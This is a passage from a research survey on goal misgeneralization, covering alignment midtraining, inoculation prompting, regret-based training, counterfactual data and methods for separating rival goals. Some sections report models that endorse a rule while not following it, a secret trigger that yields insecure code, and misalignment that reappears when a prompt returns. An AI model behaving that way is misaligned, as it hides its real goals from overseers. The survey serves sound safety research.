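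The misalignment returned when training continued for more epochs, even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could produce it, and penalizing those too kept the rate of misalignment lower. The training data still fit the broad reading, so training can still favor another representation of that reading after one is blocked.

### Documents that set the prior

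*Alignment midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on documents describing facts, rules or motives meant to guide it later. The strongest controlled test is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026).

The experimenters invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter, which assigns work by rules on qualifications and past assignments and never mentions cost. Others read about clerks who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. All the models then learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which both motives led to the same choice. The test used voyages where the two motives led to different choices. In another condition, the experimenters replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive.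 The table shows the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters.

| Motive in the documents | Choices that follow it after ambiguous examples | Choices that follow it after 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| charter | 90% | 13% |
| profit | 92% | 46% |

When the training data fit both goals, the documents almost completely determined which one the model followed, but 164 opposing examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. This is roughly how prior odds should behave. By Marty and colleagues' formula, 8,192 examples that contradict a rule 2% of the time count for about 1,160 bits against it, so an ideal learner would give up any weaker preference for the rule. A compromise such as "follow the charter unless it costs too much" also fits the mixed data. The model's behaviour partly matches this compromise, because after the opposing examples it followed the charter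 less as the charter's crew became more expensive. Designers can therefore undo the documents' effect with a few wrongly chosen demonstrations.

Documents also had less effect when the demonstrations left out some of the charter's clauses. In a further experiment, the demonstrations required only five of the seven. Documents covering all seven raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence to the other two from 19% to 53%, and that of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed clerks applying those clauses.

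The effect also depended on the kind of fine-tuning. When fine-tuning used ambiguous demonstrations, the charter documents raised charter-following in a Gemma 4 model by 34% over a control. When it used reinforcement learning on equally ambiguous tasks, without written reasoning, the difference was 8%, and both models mostly preferred profit. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. Most of these conditions had only one training run, and real developers may have better training methods.

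Baines and colleagues also repeated an earlier study by Li and colleagues (2026), whose documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America. Fine-tuning then demonstrated the liking itself. Documents about America can make a model more pro-American without any demonstrations, so the relevant quantity is an interaction:

T(both) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

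where T is how strongly the model expresses the value. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the demonstrations. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero.

Later training can also erase the effects of training on documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason step by step.

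Training on documents can also prepare a model for inoculation. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model and trained it on documents that described unsafe behaviour as belonging only to a special mode marked by that token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of answers, against 49% for a model fine-tuned with similar system prompts but not trained on the documents. Misalignment on other tests was 17% against 41%. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the other tests, so the documents brought no clear advantage.

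### Language for reinforcement learning agents

Earlier work tried to use language to give reinforcement learning agents the right goal. Starace (2023) explored describing the goal in words, and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes feedback from a language model.

An agent can be given a description of the intended goal and still learn the proxy. Suppose the CoinRun agent had read "get the coin" in every training level. A policy that ignored the sentence and ran to the right would have earned the same reward. Instructions can help if they vary during training and the reward varies with them, or if the agent already connects the word "coin" with the object.

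Feedback from a language model brings in prior knowledge more directly, because the model learned what a coin is before the agent started training. But this feedback helps identify the intended goal only if it covers levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end.

### Naming the proxy and checking the result

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that designers must know the unwanted behaviour before they can write an instruction that requests it. Sometimes a general description is enough. Tan and colleagues built a dataset in which a secret trigger in the user's message led to insecure code. An inoculation prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token", without saying which one, made the trigger ineffective. A prompt that mentioned malice but no trigger worked much less well.

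A language model can also identify which features another model should ignore. Mu and Chen trained models to predict which patients would die within 30 days, using intensive-care discharge notes. Such models can rely on the notes' templates and separators instead of the patient's condition. A language model labelled each feature as clinically relevant or as an artifact of documentation, and the system subtracted the artifacts during fine-tuning. This improved predictions over ordinary fine-tuning of the same models. However, the method depends on correct labels, because it would also subtract a clinical sign mislabelled as an artifact.

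Asking a model about its goal is a poor way to check what that goal is. With the 2% of opposing examples in its training, Baines and colleagues' charter model followed the charter in 13% of its choices, down from 90% without them, but it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often. The change was visible only on voyages where following the charter and taking the lowest price led to different choices.

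The tests must also include situations that resemble the training context. O'Brien and colleagues' model gave risky advice in 21% of answers under an ordinary prompt, but in 51% when the prompt said the model was in "quarantine mode" and omitted the special token. A newer method, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), tries to prevent this by using a learned token as the entire inoculation prompt and removing the token before deployment.

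An inoculated model can also pass the ordinary test completely and still have the trait. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers inoculated models against training data that would otherwise lead them to identify as Hitler. With one inoculation prompt, none of the models' answers did so when the system prompt was absent, but about 90% did when that prompt was restored. Slight paraphrases of the prompt also brought the behaviour back.

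## Training data that separates the goals

In the trading-voyage experiment, a small share of examples favouring the opposite motive outweighed the documents. Designers who can produce examples like these do not have to rely on a network's biases or earlier training to select the intended goal. How many they need depends on how much reward is lost by following the proxy in each example, and on whether the training algorithm searches for such examples or encounters them by chance.

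### Variety in the right place

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The obstacles and enemies varied, but the coin was always at the end of the level. This variety taught the agents to handle new levels but could not teach them to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it far less often in the test, and higher percentages helped further. Some of those coins must have been on the agent's path to the wall, so fewer than 2% of the levels penalized an agent for ignoring the coin.

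The maze result was less encouraging. The experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. The mouse did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

A likely reason is that, when the region is small, the proxy earns only slightly less reward than the intended goal. In a region of 5 by 5 squares, 24 of the 25 positions are outside the corner, so nearly every maze distinguishes "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner". But a mouse that first runs to the top right and then looks for cheese nearby loses little reward. With the discount factor of 0.999 that these agents used, a detour of 20 steps reduces the reward by 2%, whereas an agent that runs past a coin can lose all of it.

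Brown and Young's model of what agents come to value shows how a distinguishing situation affects learning. Suppose the goal is a red cross. If the cross is the only object in the maze, raising the value of "red" helps the agent reach it just as much as raising the value of "cross". If the maze also contains a red plus that earns nothing, valuing red draws the agent to the plus as well. The table shows how fast the probability of reaching the cross rises with the value of each feature when all values start at zero and similarities between features are left out.

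| Feature | Red cross alone | Red cross and red plus |
|---|---|---|
| cross | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| red | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| plus | 0 | −0.11 |

With the plus in the maze, the figure for red is the probability of reaching the cross times the probability of reaching neither object. It therefore falls towards zero as the agent gets better at reaching objects, while "cross" keeps gaining value as long as the agent sometimes goes to the plus.

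Brown and Young's agents kept valuing features of their first goal after a second stage of training, so situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy probably help more when included from the start than when added later as a correction.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each configuration of an environment a *level*. In their theory, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing to degree C, and the rest do not distinguish the goals at all. Returns range from 0 to 1. Training produces some policy whose score is within ε of the best possible.

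Their first theorem concerns the usual objective, the average return over a fixed training distribution. It shows that when α is no larger than ε, a proxy-seeking policy can count as near-optimal in training yet fall more than βC short of the best return on the intended goal in deployment.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and, where the two goals differ, does so in the way most harmful to the intended goal. In non-distinguishing levels, this policy is also optimal for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, which lowers its training average by at most α. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

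Suppose the sensor is loose in one in 100 training rooms (α = 0.01) and in nine in ten rooms in customers' homes (β = 0.9), and pursuing the reading in such a room lowers the reward by more than 0.5 (C = 0.5). Training stops when the average reward is within 0.02 of the best average (ε = 0.02). A robot that always pursues the reading loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so it meets that standard. In customers' homes it loses more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average.

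Raising the share of loose-sensor rooms in training to 4% would rule this robot out, because it would then lose more than 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. A robot that turned the sensor in only half of those rooms could still pass.

The second theorem replaces the average with *minimax expected regret*. A policy's regret is its shortfall from the best achievable return. For each policy, an adversary picks the distribution of levels that makes expected regret largest, and the objective is to make that largest regret as small as possible. Any policy within ε of the best on this objective falls at most ε short of the best return in deployment.

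A policy that can observe the level can act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The adversary could have picked the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε.

In the example, the robot loses at most 0.02 in customers' homes instead of more than 0.45. The argument does not depend on the training share α, because loose-sensor rooms only have to be among the rooms the adversary can pick, however rarely they occur by themselves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within ε of optimal on every possible distribution must be within ε of optimal for minimax regret.

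The guarantee weakens if the adversary is imperfect. If the distributions it finds can have regret up to 0.1 below the worst case, the limit in the example rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

The guarantee can weaken much more if the agent cannot tell levels apart. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the dirt is under the left rug in one and under the right rug in the other, and the robot has time to lift only one rug. Its best strategy against the adversary is to choose at random, which gives an expected regret of 0.5 in either room. Reducing regret below 0.5 in other rooms then does not improve the objective. In rooms where a perfect policy exists, the limit on regret becomes 0.52, so a robot that loses 0.5 at every loose sensor would satisfy it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that keeps reducing regret in other levels once the worst case cannot improve.

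Training for the best worst-case *return* is simpler but does not work. An adversary that minimizes return can pick mazes where walls block the cheese. Every policy earns zero in these mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. In experiments, about 80% of the adversary's mazes were unsolvable under most training distributions, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in levels where the goals coincided. An unsolvable maze has a regret of zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it.

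### From the theorems to algorithms

No one can compute the worst distribution for every policy, so practical methods approximate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two of them with the standard way of training on varied levels:

- *Domain randomization* draws a fresh batch of levels from a fixed distribution, lets the agent play them, updates the policy and repeats. It approximately maximizes average return, so the first theorem applies to it.
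- *Prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of levels, 4,096 in these experiments. In about two rounds out of three, it draws new levels from the fixed distribution and estimates the agent's regret on them without any training. In the remaining rounds, it trains the agent on stored levels, favouring those with high regret, and updates their estimates. Levels with low regret drop out of the store.
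- *ACCEL* (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) adds a step to PLR. After each round of training, it makes 12 small random changes to every level it has just used, such as removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. It keeps the edited levels if the agent's regret on them is high.

If a loose-sensor room turns up once in 10,000 draws, PLR can keep it in the store and replay it until the robot handles it well. ACCEL can also fill the store with variations on that room.

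Both methods need to estimate regret, which depends on the best return possible in a level. The ordinary estimate of regret is the agent's highest return so far in the level minus its current average return. For comparison, the experimenters wrote a program that calculated the best return exactly. In the cheese mazes, it finds the shortest path. In the maze with keys and chests, it tries 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect them.

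### How many distinguishing levels the methods needed

The tests used 13-by-13 mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Distinguishing levels had the cheese away from the corner, the cheese and dish apart, or ten keys and three chests instead of three keys and ten chests. The last column shows the approximate share that domain randomization needed to produce the intended behaviour.

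| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | 10% |
| cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but capably pursued the proxy in distinguishing levels. So although 2% was enough to improve CoinRun agents greatly, that figure does not hold in general.

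The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them learned the intended goal when the share of distinguishing levels was 1%, and some learned it with a smaller share. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. In nearly all cases, the methods trained on distinguishing levels much more often than random sampling would.

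Longer training with domain randomization was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish maze with a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. This agrees with the first theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the optimum and so reduce ε. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

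The dish maze also shows that the choice of levels matters more when the proxy is easier to detect. The experimenters had made the dish easy to detect by giving the network its position six times and the cheese's position only once. When they gave the dish's position only once, domain randomization did fairly well even with few distinguishing levels. Additional copies made networks trained with domain randomization much more likely to pursue the dish, but had little effect on those trained with the regret-based methods.

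In another test, the cheese moved only within a small region around the corner. Domain randomization did badly in random mazes for every region size, while the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded. These methods still left blind spots. When the experimenters tested trained agents on 122 cheese positions in a single maze, some agents failed at certain positions although they found the cheese at others.

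### When the regret estimate is wrong

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the ordinary regret estimate did worse than domain randomization. The distinguishing levels contain only three chests, so an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance. If the agent's best run so far opened one chest, and it still opens one on average, the estimated regret is zero, although a better policy would open all three. The method therefore did not favour the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL's edits produced more of the other levels. With exact regret, ACCEL did well in the same maze.

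In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain why common estimates of regret miss the hardest levels. One scores a level by how much better the agent does than it expected, which seems the opposite of regret. Another needs at least one very successful run. They propose looking for drops in the agent's forecasts of its return. If the agent reaches a square from which it expects a return of 0.9 but ends with 0.2, a better result was probably within reach, and the estimated regret is about 0.7. In their mazes, some of which require a key to open a door, this estimate worked better than the earlier ones.

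The method was designed to find difficult levels, though, and one of its rules could be harmful when the aim is to separate goals. Because the forecast can be too optimistic in a level that nobody could solve, the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. A mouse that always runs to the corner never solves the levels that would correct it, so those levels would score zero.

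*Frontier Learning* (2026), which uses regret to choose training problems for language models, has a similar rule that gives a problem a score of zero if the model solves it in every attempt or in none. This saves effort on impossible problems, but the rule can't distinguish them from problems the model always fails because it has the wrong goal. For example, a model that has learned always to choose option A would fail every attempt at a question whose answer is C, so the rule would discard the questions that penalize the habit.

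### Counterfactual copies

Designers who suspect a particular proxy can also modify existing examples to separate it from the intended goal. In *counterfactual data augmentation*, they copy an example, change only the suspected proxy, and keep the label. For the cleaning robot's reward model, they would copy all 10,000 records, swap "clean" and "dirty" in the sensor column, and keep the inspector's entries. In the combined data, 72% of the floors are clean whether the reading is "clean" or "dirty", so the reading no longer predicts the reward. Srivastava and colleagues applied the same idea to pairs of chatbot answers.

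In a controlled experiment reported in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The proxy was the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the patient, either back to front or front to back. In the most biased training set, 81% of the back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back images. Only 187 of the 5,904 images went against this pattern.

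Xing and colleagues used an image generator to produce a copy of each X-ray as it would have looked from the other side, keeping the original diagnosis. They compared this with two other ways of doubling the data: repeating images with the rare combinations of view and diagnosis, and making random changes such as cropping, rotating and altering the colours. To measure reliance on the proxy, they changed the view of each test image and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with effusion than to one without, so 0.5 is chance.

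| Training data | Answers that changed with the view | AUC, original images | AUC, images with the view changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| biased images only | 59.3% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| plus random changes | 65.5% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| plus repeats of rare combinations | 46.8% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| plus copies with the view changed | 11.5% | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The random changes added a lot of variety but did not vary the relationship between view and disease, and they did not help. This medical classifier result matches the one from CoinRun. The counterfactual copies brought reliance on the view close to the 7% to 9% that Xing and colleagues measured, with and without such copies, when the original images had no bias. The second column hardly shows this improvement because the original test images had the same bias as the training set.

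Xing and colleagues used differently trained generators for the training copies and the test images, so that a classifier could not do well on the test just by learning one generator's quirks. Some copies were probably still labeled with a diagnosis that no longer matched the image. In a separate test of their method, another classifier recovered the original effusion status from only 72.6% of the images with a changed view, though part of that shortfall may be the classifier's own error.

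In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) formally require an edit to set the shortcut to a chosen value and leave everything relevant to the label unchanged. They assume that the designers know the shortcut and its possible values, and that a language model can make the edits reliably.

They apply the edits when the model is in use instead of during training. Suppose a model infers people's occupations from short biographies, and in its training data 80% of surgeons but only 20% of nurses were men. If the rest of a biography fits both jobs equally well, an ideal classifier trained on these data would give "surgeon" a probability of 80% in the male version and 20% in the female version. The average is 50%, the correct answer. Matton and colleagues show that changing the shortcut shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount,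 here ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in either direction. Averaging the versions with equal weights therefore ranks all biographies correctly, though the probabilities can be wrong. If the rest of the biography favours "surgeon" by 4 to 1, the average is 72% instead of 80%.

The derivation assumes that every value of the shortcut occurs at least sometimes with every label. If all the surgeons in the training data had been men and all the nurses women, the shift would be infinite, and the average would be 50% for every biography. Averaging can correct for a shortcut that almost always matches the label, but if the match is exact, the model may not have learned any other way to predict the label.

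Someone also has to suspect the right feature. *UNMASK* (2026) screens candidate features before it generates any counterfactuals. It takes the training examples in which a feature is present without its usual label. If the model predicts the usual label for these examples significantly more often than when the feature is absent, the feature goes on to the next stage. This test also requires training examples in which the feature appears without its usual label. In the clean room, those would be dirty floors with a "clean" reading, and the record contains none.

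### What the designers must be able to supply

Regret-based training's main advantage over counterfactual copies is that nobody has to name the proxy. Both methods assume that the designers can produce situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and that the reward in those situations is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state these assumptions for their own method.

Simulators and learned models of an environment make the first assumption more realistic, because they can generate situations that nobody has recorded. But an algorithm can vary only what its designers have made variable. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, PLR had none to store. ACCEL had none to copy when its edits could not move the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, but a version whose edits could move it produced distinguishing levels by itself and prevented the misgeneralization.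 Similarly, a search through simulated living rooms cannot find one with a loose sensor if the simulator has no setting for how firmly the sensor is attached.

The second assumption fails if the designers compute the reward from the sensor reading. The equivalent requirement for counterfactual copies is that the label remains true after the edit.

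## Listing rival goals and asking which is meant

Obtaining correct rewards in the situations that separate the goals can be expensive. The robot's designers could collect photographs and sensor readings from 10,000 customers' homes far more easily than send an inspector to each. They can avoid most of those visits by training several reward models that all fit the old records, finding the homes for which the models predict different rewards, and inspecting only a few of those.

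### How few answers can be enough

Suppose k hypotheses about the goal fit the training data and one of them is right. If half of them predict "clean" for some room and half predict "dirty", an inspector's answer removes half. Repeating this leaves one hypothesis after about log₂ k answers, which is 10 for 1,000 hypotheses and 20 for a million. If the rooms are poorly chosen, so that each separates just one hypothesis from the others, 1,000 hypotheses could take 999 answers.

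No number of answers from rooms where the sensor is behind a grille can distinguish a goal about the floor from a goal about the sensor, so at least one answer has to come from a room where the sensor is loose.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

De Haan and colleagues used expert queries to choose between causal graphs, but they needed a list of features to build the graphs from. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, let a network find the rival hypotheses itself. In their example, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. The label of one cow in a desert would show which is right. The method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and also unlabelled *target data*, meaning inputs like those the system will meet in use:

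1. Build a network with several output heads. They share every layer except the last, and each head makes its own prediction.
2. Train all the heads to predict the training labels.
3. At the same time, penalize the heads if their predictions on the target data depend on one another.
4. Find the target inputs on which the heads differ most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

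Steps 2 and 3 minimize a single loss:

Σ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

L_fit is the standard cross-entropy on the training labels. L_MI is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the target data, which measures how well one head's prediction can be guessed from the other's. L_reg keeps each head's overall mix of predictions close to an expected mix, so that no head can label every target picture a cow. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

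Mutual information penalizes a head that always contradicts another as much as one that copies it. Suppose half the floors in the target homes are clean, half the sensors read "clean", and the two are unrelated:

| First head follows | Second head follows | Homes on which they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| sensor | sensor | 100% | 1 bit |
| sensor | opposite of the sensor | 0% | 1 bit |
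| sensor | floor | 50% | 0 bits |

A head that reverses the sensor reading still relies on the sensor, so contradiction alone would not show that the network had found a second feature.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on cases where the label and proxy always coincide by removing every exception from the training sets of several standard benchmarks. In Waterbirds, all the water birds then appeared over water and all the land birds over land. In one task with photographs of celebrities, a slightly open mouth always went with lipstick, and in another, attractiveness always went with a smile. In MultiNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences relate, contradictions always went with words such as "never". DivDis used two heads and 16 target labels. The worst-group figure is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of label and proxy it handled worst.

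| Task | Average, ordinary training | Average, DivDis | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.5% | 87.6% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| mouth and lipstick | 70.9% | 90.8% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| attractiveness and smile | 73.1% | 79.5% | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI | 53.2% | 79.9% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

Ordinary training had no target labels, so this comparison favors DivDis. In a fairer comparison, DivDis with four target labels did better than two methods that trained directly on 128 labels. In another, using labels to choose between two independently trained networks gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.0% on Waterbirds, because both networks had learned the background. The labels therefore helped only when the list included a network that had learned something else.

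The gains were smaller where the correlation arose naturally. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains instead. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. If the training data contain some exceptions to the correlation, methods that give them more weight can do better than DivDis. On the original celebrity data, one such method reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 55.0% for DivDis, though only when the experimenters tuned it using labels for the proxy.

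How many labels the choice takes depends on where they come from. For labels on random target inputs, Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next. If the floor head is always right and the sensor head is wrong in 40% of homes, the formula asks for 55 labels at 95% confidence. It allows for heads that both make mistakes. With a perfect floor head, six random homes would include a disagreement with 95% probability, and a single home chosen because the heads disagree there would settle the matter. One label was in fact enough in a test with digits placed beside photographs of cars and trucks.

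### Other ways to make models differ

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train their models one after another. The first learns normally. The second must fit the same training labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled data. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled input is

−ln(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the models give to "clean". If both say 0.99, the penalty is 3.9. If the second says 0.01 instead, it falls to 0.02. On digits whose colour always matched their shape in training, the better of the two models reached 90.2% on randomly coloured digits, against 12.3% for ordinary training.

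*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that whether contradiction or independence works better depends on the unlabelled data. If the sensor is wrong in every unlabelled home, a model that contradicts it everywhere follows the floor. If the sensor is right in half of them, contradicting it everywhere only reverses the reading, while a model that is independent of the sensor can follow the floor. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mix moved away from the one that suited it. The designers would need to know roughly how often the proxy fails before choosing the penalty.

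In 2022, Teney and colleagues published a method that needs no target data. It trains many models and penalizes pairs whose outputs are sensitive to the same parts of the training inputs. Lee and colleagues compared it with DivDis on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. Sixteen separate models did about as well as four DivDis heads, and Teney and colleagues had done better with up to 96 models. But when Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, their version of the method found only the easiest picture, a handwritten digit. Morwani and colleagues also avoid target data. They train one network, remove from the inputs the directions it relied on, and train a second network on what is left, which made the pair more robust to random noise. Without target data, neither method can identify which differences between models will matter in use.

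### From labels to goals

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored, without reward, 50 levels with the coin in random places. An algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and picked the coin. That choice provided one bit of information, the amount the log₂ k rule predicts for two hypotheses. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function.

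| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.7% |

Most of the coins the ordinary agent collected were on its way. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, so its goal had changed, although it still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Because ACE is proprietary, it is hard for others to judge whether ACE would find the right pair of rewards in a more complex game.

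*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to train a language model on several reward functions at once, so that its outputs cover all of them. In one test on maths problems, each of four rewards required a correct answer of a different length. Adding up the rewards would not be enough to produce variety, because if each of several correct answers has its own reward function, the sum is 1 for any of them, and a model could earn it by always giving the same one. A user could choose between the varied outputs, but the method does not discover rival goals that nobody had thought of, because the designers wrote the competing rewards themselves.

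### Choosing where to watch an expert

An expert's behaviour can take the place of labels if the designers choose where the expert acts. A cleaner who ignores a loose sensor and vacuums the floor has answered the robot designers' question. Amin and Singh show how far this can go when an experimenter may set the consequences of every action:

1. Pair up the states and let the expert either stay in a state or move to its partner. The choice reveals which of the two has the higher reward. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the candidates for the best state. Repeat this to find the best state, and do the same for the worst.
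2. In every other state, let the expert either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the expert gambles, raise α, and otherwise lower it, halving the remaining range each time.

For 100 states, finding the best state takes seven experiments, and finding the worst takes another seven. Six more rounds of gambles then place every other state's reward within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. These twenty experiments determine the whole reward function to that precision, apart from its units and zero point.

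Real experimenters have less freedom. In a simulation, Amin and Singh could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Their algorithm chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, even if the expert then behaved in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 at best. These figures assume an expert who acts optimally in every maze. If the expert were a person with unknown biases, new mazes would not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image explanation.

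### Agents that ask for help

In all these methods, the designers look for the informative cases before deployment. An agent could instead ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. In levels with randomly placed coins, the agent could hand single moves to an expert, a second agent trained on such levels. It asked for help whenever its uncertainty about the next move passed a threshold, and they measured how its success varied with the share of moves on which it asked.

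Asking always helped, even when it was rare. But when the agent asked only when uncertain, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin, and seldom at the coin. An agent that has learned to run right isn't uncertain when it passes a coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the requests came early in the level. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked about as well as asking at random if the detector used the agent's internal features, and worse if it used the raw images.

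Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to learn when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The controller that was given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it was not. The other was given only the original agent's internal features. It asked 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent does not represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than agents that could not see it, but any information about the coin in the features was too weak for the controller to use.

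Requests also take up the expert's time. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by subtracting a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step for each step under the expert's control. If an expert earns 10 in 100 steps and α is 0.5, each step of help reduces the agent's reward by 0.05, and an agent that hands over 20 steps has to gain more than 1 from them to benefit. Across 19 environments, no method of deciding when to ask came first in more than three, and random asking again beat more elaborate rules in several. Most of these environments made the task harder or changed its appearance rather than separating two goals, so the results are more informative about asking for help when an agent lacks skill than when it pursues the wrong goal.

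Disagreement among rival models could give a better warning than one agent's uncertainty. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five kinds of picture, then showed them pictures of other kinds. Ordinary groups often gave their answers to these a probability above 0.9, while groups trained to disagree mostly stayed below 0.7 and had nearly the same accuracy on familiar pictures. In CoinRun, a reward model for reaching the coin and another for reaching the right-hand end would disagree at the coin, in time for the agent to stop for it.

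### When the right goal is not on the list

A diverse list of hypotheses may not contain the right one. Suppose the target data are two clean rooms, and one hypothesis calls only the first room clean, another only the second, and a third neither. Any two of these hypotheses agree on at most one room, but none is right about both. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n target inputs there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses (1,999 for 1,000 rooms) that fit the training data and agree pairwise on at most half the target inputs, while none does better than guessing.

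Listing two hypotheses works in practice because inductive bias favours features that people also find meaningful, so the method still depends on the bias it was supposed to correct. Performance fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the best combination of network and pretraining was replaced with the second best, and asking for five hypotheses instead of two did not reverse the drop. More hypotheses did help with the collages, which had four features to find.

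The target data can also fail to separate the hypotheses. Benoit and colleagues expect accuracy to fall to chance as the share of target inputs on which proxy and label agree approaches 100%. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which occurs when the target data differ too obviously from the training data. If all the customers' homes have carpets and none of the training rooms do, a second model can follow the sensor on bare floors and contradict it on carpets. It then satisfies both parts of the loss without learning anything about dirt.

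A correct answer about which goal is meant helps only if the system uses it. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent that kept following a misleading partner could in principle have noticed its mistakes, because each observation included its past reward.

Finally, the person being asked has to know the answer. Anyone can see which of two CoinRun images shows the agent getting a coin, but an inspector who can only go by the sensor reading would select the sensor model.

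## When the reward itself is computed from the observable

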